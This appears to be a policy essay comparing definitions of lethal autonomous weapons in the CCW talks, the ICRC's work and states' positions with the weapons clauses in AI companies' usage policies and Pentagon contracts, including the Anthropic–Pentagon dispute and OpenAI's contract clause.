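If he is right, the server that sends its ten choices straight to the guns forms an autonomous weapon together with them. This case was hard to classify under the American directive. Sari further notes that a component might fall within the definition merely because it is capable of contributing. Governments might then have to include it in the legal review of new weapons required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. He finds it unclear whether the group intended this.

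A general-purpose model is an obvious candidate for such a component. It can read the reports, rank the vehicles and write the fire order, and whether a person intervenes between the ranking and the order depends on how engineers have connected it. On the literal reading, the network might count as autonomous even when an officer approves everything, if it could also run without the officer. States seem unlikely to accept that result, since it could cover a large part of a modern headquarters. They would probably insist that the required approval is part of the system.

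### The Red Cross definition

The ICRC reached its broad definition well before the group had one. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021), the record of a March 2016 meeting with representatives of 20 states and 14 individual experts, focuses on autonomy in a weapon's "critical functions", meaning the selection and attack of targets. Any weapon that performs these functions without human intervention counts, whether or not it uses AI, is lethal, or can learn or reason. The definition covers air-defence guns and missiles, systems that shoot down rockets approaching a tank, and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. Mines can also fit it, as a very crude case.

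The ICRC wants to prohibit two groups of autonomous weapons, those whose effects people cannot adequately foresee and those that target human beings, and to regulate the rest. A ban on everything this broad definition covers would include ships' defences against missiles, which no navy will give up.

In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for the last session, the ICRC asked states not to weaken the definition in paragraph 25. It also proposed a ban, which the group had left out, on LAWS that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which such weapons would not put civilians, the wounded and surrendering soldiers at serious risk, and it expects that police forces and armed groups would acquire them.

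The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars, and exclude objects that are targets only because of their use at the time. The ICRC's example of an excluded object is a civilian bus that carries soldiers one day but is carrying passengers again by the time the weapon strikes. In the valley, the rule would allow an autonomous attack on missile launchers but not on farm lorries that sometimes bring them fuel. Earlier drafts contained a similar limit, which the group removed.

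### Narrow and broad positions of states

Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* traces the most common definition of autonomous weapons to the Pentagon's 2012 policy. Several governments, however, chose much narrower definitions. The table lists their papers and policies alongside later positions, with dates, because some have changed considerably.

| State | Date | Position | Effect on existing weapons |
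|---|---|---|---|
| China | April 2018 | LAWS have at least five traits: they are lethal, act with no human control throughout the task, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn beyond human expectations | Excludes any weapon that its crew can stop or aim |
| China | July 2022 | Ban "unacceptable" systems with these traits; "acceptable" ones may be highly autonomous under human control | Still excludes them from the ban |
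| UK | August 2017 | An autonomous system understands "higher-level intent" and chooses its own course of action | Excluded everything the UK had |
| UK | June 2022 | Weapons that identify, select and attack need "context-appropriate human involvement" | Includes them, on a flexible condition |
| France | 2016 | LAWS have no human supervision and no link to the chain of command | Excludes any weapon under orders |
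| France | July 2022 | With six other European states: outlaw fully autonomous systems outside human control, regulate other weapons with autonomy | Regulates them |
| Russia | September 2026 | Existing law applies in full; no case for new limits; states choose the form of human control | Leaves all of them alone |
| India | December 2023 | Voted against the UN General Assembly's first resolution on the subject, preferring the CCW | None |
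| Israel | December 2023 | Abstained on the same resolution | None |
| Austria | August 2018 and September 2026 | A treaty to secure "meaningful human control"; humans must always remain in control | Would restrict some |
| 42 states | September 2025 | The rolling text is a sufficient basis for negotiations | Accepts a broad definition that includes many |

The General Assembly voted 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions, for a resolution that called for the UN to collect states' views. India and Israel are difficult to place on a scale from narrow to broad definitions, because a government's vote on the resolution shows what it thinks of the process but little about how it defines autonomous weapons.

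Brazil spoke for the 42 states, which Automated Decision Research quotes as ready to negotiate "on the basis of the rolling text". They did not propose a competing definition, so their position on the definition is the chair's. According to WILPF, the women's peace organisation behind Reaching Critical Will, support for negotiating on his text grew to more than 70 states during the March 2026 session, when a group of African states joined. By November, the coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

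### What a narrow definition does

The clearest example is China's 2018 list, which requires a LAWS to have five traits. The valley drone has the first two because it kills without anyone's involvement at the moment of attack. It lacks the other three because its crew can recall it, it attacks only launchers, and it doesn't learn in flight, so it is not a LAWS under this definition. China could therefore support a complete ban on LAWS and still build any number of these drones.

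The list also makes the ban nearly redundant. The law of war already forbids indiscriminate weapons, and commanders have little reason to want a weapon that nobody can stop. France's 2016 wording has the same weakness, because an army that lost every link to its own weapon would regard that as a malfunction. The French government said at the time that such weapons did not yet exist.

A narrow definition of lethal autonomous weapons makes a ban easier to agree on, but states give up nothing by accepting it. States have used automatic defences at sea for decades, and a ban that included them would fail at once, whereas every state can renounce weapons defined by a short list of extreme features. A government that says "We oppose lethal autonomous weapons" may be willing to scrap half its drone programme or none of it, depending on a definition that the announcement usually omits.

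When the British Ministry of Defence wrote its 2017 definition, no machine came near to understanding "higher-level intent", and the ministry could truthfully say that it neither had autonomous weapons nor planned any. Today an officer could type "stop launches from this valley tonight" and have a language model propose several courses of action, choose one and send instructions to drones. Whether the model understands the order is an open question, but it behaves much more like the machine the doctrine describes than a Phalanx does. The definition was written to keep the category empty, but it might now cover general-purpose models while leaving out a simpler drone that looks for launchers by their shape.

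Britain gave up that approach in 2022. Its newer policy defines the category broadly, to include any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. The policy requires people to be involved in a way that suits the context, and setting a weapon's limits in advance may be enough. A government can keep all its weapons under this wording too, if it judges the human involvement in each to be appropriate. At the UN preparatory meeting of September 2026, Britain welcomed the group's report and asked for a mandate that could command broad support, but it did not ask for a treaty.

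Russia sees no reason for new rules on autonomous weapons, so it doesn't need a narrow definition of them. Its delegate told the same meeting that these weapons have big advantages and can reduce harm, and that each state should decide what forms human control takes.

In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2026, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue for asking how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous. This approach fits the weapons better than a single dividing line, since a homing missile, a Phalanx and the valley drone differ by degrees. It is less useful for a prohibition, which must specify the level of autonomy at which it begins to apply.

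### "Meaningful human control"

Many states that want a treaty have preferred to argue about the human role. The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. In August 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a treaty to ensure such control over the critical functions of autonomous weapons. The ICRC used the phrase again after the November 2026 review conference.

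The word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" is meant to exclude control that exists only on paper. Supporters of the phrase would say that an officer with ten seconds and a blurred picture has very little control, even if the procedure formally gives the officer control. The phrase could therefore cover decision-support systems, which a definition based on "without intervention" does not. But no treaty defines it, so two governments can both endorse it and still disagree about which weapons meet it.

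The phrase does not appear in the December text, which requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control". "Context-appropriate" allows the amount of control to fall as well as rise, much as "appropriate" does in the Pentagon's directive, though the American phrase mentions only judgment. The December text compensates with concrete measures. States should:

- keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations;
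- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that the weapon may make by itself;
- ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without a person, for instance through machine learning during the mission;
- make sure that someone can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable itself;
- keep it within a defined perimeter and restrict it to military objects.

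The officer in the valley could also satisfy much of this by citing the same boundary and time limit as under the American directive and adding a maximum of three strikes and a working recall signal. None of the measures requires a person to approve each target.

The measure on mission parameters would be harder to apply to a language model in charge of several drones. Such a model plans, observes the result and plans again, which is the reason to use it for the job. If it finds the launchers gone and sends the drones to the next valley, it has changed the area of the mission, but it probably hasn't if it only reorders the search within the first valley. Someone would have to write down beforehand which of its decisions count as parameters.

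States already disagree about how strictly to read such rules. On the last day of the talks, Türkiye stated for the record that paragraph 36D of the final report does not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has already authorised. It added that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. It also said the report should not be read as requiring the sharing of source code or training data.

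## What the companies' public usage policies forbid

Governments have argued for twelve years over which weapons count as autonomous. AI companies can mostly avoid that question in their public usage policies because several of them forbid all weapons work. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's list of prohibited uses includes the phrase "autonomous weapon".

A general ban applies to ordinary customers. A hobbyist who asks Claude to write the aiming code for an armed drone breaks Anthropic's rules, no matter how closely they plan to supervise the drone. Both companies reserve the right to agree on other terms with governments, so armed forces may be subject to different rules.

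### Anthropic's ban on weapons work

The fifth and current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, dates the previous version to September 2025, so that version was in force when Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in February 2026.

The section headed "Do Not Develop or Design Weapons" has six items. Three of them cover most of what an army might want:

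- developing, producing, modifying, designing or testing weapons, or other systems "designed to deliver lethal or destructive force";
- developing or operating software or components for testing or operating weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement";
- putting weapons onto drones, vehicles or "any unmanned or autonomous platforms".

The other items deal with illegal arms sales and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and explosives.

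The section applies regardless of how much a weapon does by itself. It forbids a drone whose pilot picks every target as well as one that finds and attacks targets on its own, so applying it doesn't require defining "select". The word "autonomous" describes the platform, so the ban covers a self-driving truck even if a soldier aims its gun by hand.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) banned producing, modifying, designing, marketing or distributing weapons, but did not mention using them. The new text also bans operating weapon software. IT之家's *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026), a Chinese news item relaying a report from The Verge, describes this as a wider ban and adds that Anthropic had found several attempts to build guidance or control software for weapons with Claude. By contrast, Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of the changes as clarifications of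 existing rules, though it cites new patterns of misuse in weapons development.

Whether the change extends the ban or clarifies it matters most for the word "targeting". If the word means the whole targeting cycle, the ban covers software that ranks forty suspected launchers for an officer. But the clause lists targeting as one of the "weapons functionalities of weapons systems", which sounds more like the part of a weapon that aims it. Under that reading, the ban would not cover a ranking program on a headquarters server, which Directive 3000.09 also leaves out.

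Anthropic interprets its own policy, and would probably choose the wider meaning for a customer it did not trust. It could also apply the section on surveillance, which forbids customers to monitor things such as location, movements or communications to "target or track a person or their property" without the person's consent, and gives "battlefield management" as an example. Enemy soldiers do not consent to being tracked, so this rule covers much ordinary military intelligence work, such as searching a day's intercepted messages for mentions of one forest road.

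Software that followed only vehicles might escape a literal reading, because a missile launcher belongs to a state, not to "a person". That reading would be odd, though, since the policy names battlefield management as an example and military equipment is much of what a battlefield contains. The 2024 version also named battlefield management, but protected only a person's location, emotional state and communications. The 2026 version adds property and makes clear that analysing data someone has already collected counts as tracking, so the rule applies whether a staff officer gives Claude last week's drone footage or a live feed.

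The policy restricts particular uses of Claude rather than whole industries, so a missile manufacturer, and presumably an army, may use it for payroll or job adverts.

### Human control over civilian machines

Anthropic's detailed rules on autonomy cover civilian hardware. They apply when a machine acts on Claude's output without a person's approval and could hurt someone. A qualified person must be able to watch the machine and stop it at any time. The machine must stop or go into a safe state if that person intervenes or if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. A controller that doesn't depend on the model must set limits on things like speed and operating area.

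These conditions apply to drones. A farmer could let Claude fly an unarmed drone to look for lost sheep if a person monitored the flight and could intervene, and if the flight controller kept the drone within a set area. If the drone carried a grenade, the flight would be unacceptable however closely it was supervised.

The rule on lost connections would also prohibit a drone that keeps operating after jamming cuts its link. Anthropic therefore requires more supervision for civilian machines than Directive 3000.09 requires for weapons.

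The policy has similar rules for advice. Before anyone acts on a recommendation from Claude about, say, a mortgage, a medical treatment or an asylum claim, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" it and have the authority to change it. Target recommendations are not among the eleven areas this rule covers, because the policy bans them or comes close to it. If a government contract lifts the weapons ban, the public policy therefore has no rule on reviewing target lists to replace it. The parties would have to write one, and the standard for mortgages would be a reasonable place to start, since it requires a competent reviewer with real authority. It would do little to limit the pace of reviews, because it sets no minimum review time either.

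### The exception for government customers

In contracts with certain government customers, the policy lets Anthropic "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities". The only condition is that Anthropic judges the contract's restrictions and safeguards adequate. Anthropic probably added this clause in the revision of 26 June 2024, because Rijo lists two versions for that month and Anthropic archived one that seems identical except that it lacks the clause.

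Anthropic's help page *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* limits the clause, which on its own would let the company tailor the weapons section as freely as any other. In the version of the page from December 2025, Anthropic gives foreign intelligence analysis by carefully selected government bodies as an example of what it may allow, and states that all other restrictions remain, including the one on the "design or use of weapons". When deciding on an exception, Anthropic considers whether the model suits the task, the agency's legal powers and willingness to keep talking to the company, the safeguards against misuse and mistakes, and how much independent and democratic oversight the agency is under.

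It makes sense to exempt foreign intelligence analysis, because the surveillance section would otherwise forbid it. The exemption also covers much of the targeting cycle. With this exception alone, an analyst could use Claude to help find, fix and track a launcher, but would have to stop at some point before choosing a missile. The exact point is unclear because the help page doesn't separate intelligence about a target from the use of a weapon against it.

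The reported military use of Claude is hard to reconcile with that page. According to Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), Claude has been available in a classified cloud since November 2024 to summarise intelligence and support operational decisions. Drinkall describes the contracts that Anthropic, Google and xAI won in July 2025 as covering "planning, targeting, and secure C2 [command and control] environments". Press reports later placed Claude inside Maven during the strikes on Iran. The public weapons ban stayed in place throughout. ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, captured the ban on 6 March 2026 and classed it as categorical in its record *Universal Prohibition on Weapons Development* (2026).

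Anthropic could say that none of this was "use of weapons", because Claude analysed information and people chose and fired the weapons. On that view, the help page was accurate and used "weapons" in a narrow sense. The November 2026 policy makes this view harder to defend, because it lists targeting under weapons.

It seems more likely that the Pentagon contract allowed more than the help page described. According to Fortune, the contract excluded two uses, one of them fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic would not have needed to exclude those weapons separately if its general weapons ban had still applied to the Pentagon. Lawyers sometimes forbid the same thing twice, but the Pentagon was demanding unrestricted use and would surely have objected first to a ban on all weapons. The reported quarrel was about the two narrow exclusions.

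The help page may also have been out of date. It limited exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, a tier in Anthropic's scheme for matching safeguards to how dangerous a model's abilities are, but Anthropic had released its strongest models under the stricter Level 3 since May 2025. Taken literally, the page would have allowed the Pentagon only the company's weaker models, unless the custom models that Amodei has mentioned were subject to different rules.

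A reader who had only the public documents would have concluded that no military customer could use Claude for weapons, but the Pentagon's permitted uses depended on an unpublished contract.

### OpenAI's ban and its principles for approved customers

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE" (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons). The ban on procurement is broader than Anthropic's, which covers only illegal purchases, so a police force would need an exception to use GPT to compare tenders for rifles. But OpenAI doesn't mention components, software or targeting, and it is unclear whether a ranked list of launchers counts as weapons "use".

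OpenAI forbids using its services for national security, law enforcement or intelligence without its review and approval, so for an army the question of whether a use counts as weapons work hardly arises. The rule depends on the purpose, not the weapon, so it covers an intelligence officer who only wants intercepts translated. Another rule forbids automating high-stakes actions without human review where they materially affect a person's rights or safety, and it lists national security among the areas covered.

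Once OpenAI approves a customer, a longer document applies, the *Principles for National Security Partnerships*. In it, OpenAI refuses to support the use of force "without appropriate human judgment and accountability". This includes systems that "autonomously identify, select, and engage targets" without human-defined operational limits and appropriate levels of human authorisation. The Geneva text uses the same verbs, and the Pentagon's directive also uses "appropriate" to qualify the human role it requires.

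Unlike the directive, OpenAI's document explains what "appropriate" judgment means. Such judgment requires people to make informed decisions about the conditions of deployment, including the type of target, the duration, the area and other constraints, but it doesn't require "a human decision on every discrete system action".

The officer who sends a drone over the valley for forty minutes to attack anything shaped like a launcher has made each of those decisions. The drone is an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09, but OpenAI could approve it under its principles. Those principles require AI to be reliable enough for its purpose, so the company might refuse the drone if, for instance, its model confuses launchers with fuel tankers. But it would refuse because of poor reliability or supervision, not because the drone picks its own targets.

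This is looser than OpenAI's best-known statement on the subject. *Our agreement with the Department of War*, which announced OpenAI's Pentagon deal, set three red lines, including "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". That red line has no exception for systems operating within well-chosen limits of time and place. One could reconcile the two by arguing that a drone within such limits is not really autonomous, but then "autonomous" would have a different meaning from the Pentagon's.

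OpenAI's usage policies aren't quite consistent with the principles either. They make approved national security work "subject to the requirements described above", which seem to include human review of high-stakes automated actions. A strike by the valley drone is an automated action that affects somebody's safety, and nobody reviews it before it happens. The policies therefore forbid a strike that the principles would allow, unless OpenAI counts the officer's planning as a review or grants an exception, which it allows itself to do for particular partners, uses and conditions.

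OpenAI is more explicit about recommended targets than any of the definitions governments use. It says targeting-related uses are "not categorically disallowed", but systems that automate substantial parts of the targeting process need "heightened scrutiny". Reviewers should consider what the system does, how close it is to the use of force and whether people can manage it effectively. OpenAI also wants judgment to be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal", and recognises that reviewers may defer to a system or lack the capacity to check it.

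Those are the right worries about the officer with the list of forty, but they are factors for a reviewer to weigh, and OpenAI has set no threshold at which a list becomes unacceptable. It expects the meaning to become clear through a series of decisions, which it compares to case law. Unlike courts, which publish their cases, OpenAI promises only to share its precedents internally, as far as the law and security allow. An outsider cannot tell whether approval at three minutes per target would pass.

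Anthropic's policy allows exceptions through tailored contracts and leaves any minimum standard to a help page and the contracts themselves. OpenAI's policy sets a public but fairly low minimum by requiring every customer to meet its requirements on human judgment over force, whatever other rules the company waives.

### How OpenAI, Google and Meta changed their rules

Drinkall writes that OpenAI, Google and Meta all quietly removed their prohibitions on military use. All three did loosen their policies, but they dropped rather different restrictions.

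Before 10 January 2024, OpenAI forbade activity with a "high risk of physical harm", and gave weapons development and "military and warfare" as examples. Lifeboat Foundation's *OpenAI’s policy update signals for the future of AI and military* (2024) interpreted this as a complete ban on defence customers. That may overstate it, since running an army's payroll carries no high risk of physical harm, though few companies would have wanted to test whether such uses were allowed. The January revision dropped "military and warfare" but kept a ban on developing or using weapons, so armies could become customers as long as they did not use OpenAI's services for weapons.

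In October 2025 OpenAI merged its rules into one set for all products. That text, preserved in a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* hosted by the software firm Databricks, already contained today's weapons clause and required approval for national security and intelligence work. The latest revision added law enforcement and introduced the principles. In less than three years OpenAI has gone from naming warfare as a forbidden activity to publishing conditions for the use of force. The company calls its principles "an evolution in our approach" and attributes this evolution to changes in AI's capabilities, safeguards and the threats that democracies face.

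In 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, Google published a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people. The list limited what Google itself would build and did not bind its customers. Google deleted it in February 2025 and now promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law. A pledge about a company's own conduct can cover whether its engineers may adapt a model for a weapon. A usage policy does not address this, because it only restricts what customers may do with a finished model.

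Meta, unlike the other two, kept its ban. It publishes the parameters of its Llama models under a licence that forbids military and warfare applications as well as weapon development. In November 2024 Meta announced that American defence and security agencies and their contractors could use Llama anyway. Drinkall dates the first contract for Defense Llama, a version that Scale AI trained for military planning, to the day of the announcement. Meta later extended the exemption to some allied governments. The ban therefore exempts the customers whose military use matters most to the United States, and a Pentagon contractor may use Llama to draft plans of attack. It still covers all military use by everyone else, so a French start-up without an exemption may not use Llama even to schedule an army's truck repairs.

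### Rules about human authorisation, and no rules at all

The wording of the remaining companies' texts, including Google's and Meta's, dates from 2025. Companies revise such documents often, so some of the wording may have changed since.

Amazon's responsible AI policy has a narrow rule that forbids customers to use the AI services sold through its cloud to perform a lethal function in a weapon without human authorisation or control. Unlike Anthropic's and OpenAI's weapons clauses, this rule depends on the human role. It permits customers to use the services to design weapons, write guidance software, rank launchers, or fly a drone whose operator approves each shot.

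The clause may permit more than that, because it joins authorisation and control with "or", so a weapon needs only one of them. A Phalanx gun in automatic mode, with an officer ready to stop it, is arguably under human control though nobody authorises each burst. The officer who launched the valley drone could claim to have authorised whatever it hits, since Amazon doesn't say whether authorisation must refer to a particular target. The term "lethal function" also leaves unclear whether the clause covers weapons that attack only objects, a problem the Geneva group tried to fix.

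Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI services forbids customers to let the services make decisions without appropriate human oversight where these could seriously affect someone, including by physical injury. This general rule would cover an armed drone as well as a hospital robot. xAI, which makes the Grok models, forbids developing weapons of mass destruction and seriously harming human life, and has no clause on conventional arms. Google's list of prohibited uses for its generative AI has no specific rule on autonomous weapons.

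Some open-weight models come with no restrictions on use. The Chinese company DeepSeek used to attach a licence that forbade any military use, but in January 2025 it released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone do anything with the software as long as they keep the copyright notice. The French company Mistral publishes several of its models under the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence. An arms manufacturer can build any of these models into a weapon without breaching its licence.

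| Company and text | What it forbids | Does it mention autonomy? | Does it mention a human decision? | Exception for governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, usage policy, 12 November 2026 | Developing weapons; weapon software, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement" | Only for platforms that may not carry weapons | Not for weapons | Contracts may tailor the restrictions |
| OpenAI, usage policies, 20 November 2026 | "weapons development, procurement, or use" | Not in the policy, but in the principles for approved customers | Human review of high-stakes automated actions | Case by case, with human judgment over force as a minimum |
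| Meta, Llama licence, 2025 | Military and warfare applications; weapon development | No | No | American agencies and contractors, some allies |
| Amazon, responsible AI policy, 2025 | A lethal function in a weapon without human authorisation or control | By implication | Yes | None stated |
| Google, prohibited uses for generative AI, 2025 | Illegal and dangerous activities in general | No | Only for decisions that affect individual rights | None specific to armed forces |
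| DeepSeek, R1 licence, 2025 | Nothing | No | No | None needed |

Bans on military use, on weapons and on unauthorised killing overlap only in part. Only a military ban like Meta's prohibits an army from using a model for its payroll. Meta's ban applies less directly to a gun club that wants a motorised turret, which Anthropic's and OpenAI's weapons bans clearly forbid. Amazon's rule against unauthorised killing covers neither case, but it applies to a finished weapon in the field, whoever owns it.

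The policies also differ in how well they work when the customer is a defence ministry. A ban on all weapons work is better at stopping hobbyists, criminals and small arms firms, but no army can accept one when buying a model for use near weapons. The company has to waive the ban, and the waiver may also remove the protection against autonomous weapons. Anthropic had to negotiate a separate exclusion of fully autonomous weapons with the Pentagon, using wording that its usage policy had never needed to define. Amazon's clause restricts so little that an army could accept it unchanged.

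## What the companies' military contracts forbid

When a defence ministry wants to use a model near weapons, the company has to replace its public ban with negotiated terms. Most of these terms are secret. Some of Anthropic's came out in court, OpenAI published its clause on weapons, and journalists obtained part of Google's.

### "Any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, adopted an AI strategy in a six-page memo from Hegseth. He told the under secretary for acquisition to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. He also wanted the military to have new models within 30 days of their public release. His flagship projects included AI agents to help with work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

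The Pentagon had placed this demand on Anthropic before the memo made it a rule for all suppliers. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its lawsuit against the Pentagon, dates the demand to September 2025, when the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that gives the department's staff access to commercial models.

Hegseth did not define "lawful". An attack directed at civilians is unlawful whether a person or a machine selects the target, but no treaty bans autonomous weapons as a class, and the Pentagon's own directive allows them after senior review. Sending a drone over the valley to hunt for missile launchers is therefore a lawful use, provided its attacks respect the law of war. Even skipping the senior review might not make it unlawful, because departmental policy, not law, requires the review. If Congress passes the Senate committee's bill,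 which would write the review into law, the same wording in existing contracts will probably exclude more than it does today. A company that accepts the term leaves it to Congress and the Pentagon to decide which weapons are off limits.

### What Anthropic refused and what it accepted

The court record confirms that Anthropic's terms with the Pentagon were looser than its public documents suggested. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the usage policy for Pentagon work in January 2026 permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In the negotiations Anthropic agreed to drop most other restrictions but kept those two.

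Anthropic does not appear to have published the clause, and descriptions of it differ. The court papers use the phrase "lethal autonomous warfare", and the company's brief describes a broad prohibition on using Claude "in connection with" it. Amodei's public statement of 26 February refers to "fully autonomous weapons".

These differences would matter if the two sides disputed a particular system. "In connection with" could cover software that Claude writes for a weapon but never runs. "Warfare" could cover a network of sensors, servers and guns in which no single part is an autonomous weapon. "Lethal" might exclude a drone that attacks only empty radar stations, a difficulty the Geneva group also had with the word.

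Amodei defines fully autonomous weapons as those that both "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate the selection and engagement of targets. The second condition resembles the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, but the first makes the category smaller. A Phalanx gun supervised by an officer who can stop it is autonomous under the Pentagon's directive, but it does not take humans out of the loop entirely, so Anthropic's exclusion would not cover it.

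The valley drone is harder to classify. An officer chose the valley, the hour and the type of target, and may still be able to recall the drone. If any of that counts as keeping a human in the loop, almost no weapon is fully autonomous, because somebody always launches it. It seems more sensible to judge each attack separately, so that the exclusion covers the drone once nobody can stop a particular strike. But a Pentagon lawyer could argue that the officer's choices mean the drone isn't "entirely" autonomous, and so the exclusion doesn't cover it.

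Amodei treated "partially autonomous weapons, like those used today in Ukraine" as permitted and called them vital to the defence of democracy. A drone would fit that description if its pilot picked a truck as the target and the drone completed its dive after jamming cut the link. Anthropic's public policy forbids customers to put weapons on any drone, so its position towards the Pentagon was far more permissive than towards everyone else.

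He also had no objection in principle to the weapons he refused to support, and thought they might one day be critical to national defence. He refused because he thought today's frontier models were not reliable enough to power them and the necessary guardrails didn't exist. In an email to the Pentagon on 15 January, he said the proposed limits were based on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and denied second-guessing how the department conducts operations. He offered joint research to make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted the offer by the time of his statement.

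If the models became reliable enough and somebody built the guardrails, Anthropic would have no stated reason to keep excluding autonomous weapons. Amodei did not name an error rate the models would have to reach or a test they would have to pass. He defended the exclusion of mass surveillance as a matter of democratic values, so better technology would not remove that objection.

It is also unclear how absolute the weapons limit was. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, declared in the litigation that Anthropic's leaders had described a procedure for exceptions at a meeting on 4 December 2025, under which the department would have to call the company in real time. Michael described this as a claim to an approval role in military operations, while Anthropic denies ever asking for one. They may be describing the same conversation. An exception procedure makes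 a limit more flexible on paper, but in the field a target could escape while an officer is on the phone with the company.

Amodei told the Pentagon that he knew of no operation that the restrictions had obstructed. He rejected the Pentagon's last offer before the deadline. Fortune quoted Anthropic as saying that the new wording had "made virtually no progress" on keeping Claude out of fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

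### The dispute in court

On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept "all lawful uses". If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either label Anthropic a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. In early March the government formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in northern California, temporarily blocked the measures before her on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and she set aside the designation under the narrower statute.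 She also noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI vendor.

The second designation, under a 2018 law on supply-chain security, went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend it and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority read the law to cover a vendor that shapes its model's behaviour through training, even with "noble intentions". The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, so the judges did not have to define an autonomous weapon. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she did not think Congress had meant the law for a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. The Pentagon said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products,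 including inside Maven. Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as open in mid-November.

### OpenAI's clause, word by word

OpenAI reached its agreement on classified work on 27 February, the day of Trump's order, and published the main clause a day later. The first sentence lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. Under the next sentence, the system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons" if "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

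The published text does not define "independently". It could mean without a person approving each attack, or without any person involved at all. If an officer approves a plan in the morning and GPT sends drones after targets all afternoon, GPT is acting independently under the first reading but probably not under the second.

"Direct" suggests giving orders to weapons from outside, as orchestration software does. The word less clearly covers writing a weapon's software or recommending targets to an officer. "Autonomous weapons" presumably has the meaning given in Directive 3000.09, which the clause cites in its next sentence. If so, the restriction doesn't apply when GPT steers a drone towards a truck that the drone's operator has selected, because that drone is semi-autonomous.

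Because of the condition at the end, the clause forbids a use only if GPT would be independently directing an autonomous weapon and some rule requires human control in that case. The directive, the obvious candidate, calls for "appropriate" human judgment, not human control. The clause lets GPT direct the valley drone unless another law or policy requires human control over it, and it forbids nothing if no rule requires human control over any autonomous weapon.

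Where such a rule does exist, it already forbids the use. The clause works like a lease that prohibits smoking wherever smoking is illegal.

*Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) similarly concludes that the condition merely restates the permission for all lawful purposes. It quotes Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI, who thinks the only real restriction on the department beyond the law is its own policy, which it can change whenever it wants.

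Bullock's remaining restriction has some value. Suppose senior reviewers approve a drone on condition that an operator supervises every attack, and a unit then has GPT run it unsupervised. The unit has broken departmental policy but perhaps no law. Under the clause, it has also breached the contract, which OpenAI says it could then terminate. If the contract simply allowed "any lawful use", OpenAI might have no grounds to terminate it.

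The second half of the restriction may accomplish more. It bars GPT from taking over other high-stakes decisions that require a person's approval under the same authorities. Such requirements exist, since a staff that finds a launcher often has to send its recommendation to someone with authority to approve the strike. Where a rule requires that approval, GPT may not give it, but it may still write the recommendation, because to "assume" a decision is to take it over, not just to influence it.

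The contract's last sentence on weapons requires rigorous testing of any AI used in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, and cites the directive, dated 25 January 2023. This requirement suggests that the contract does not keep AI out of autonomous weapons altogether.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI denies that the deal lets the Pentagon power autonomous weapons with its models, and it has safeguards beyond the clause. It supplies the models only through the cloud, not on "edge" devices (hardware in the field, such as a drone). It runs, and keeps full discretion over, its own safety controls, including classifiers that look for forbidden uses. Its engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work with the government. OpenAI considers this arrangement stronger than Anthropic's original contract, and says other labs have relied mainly on usage policies.

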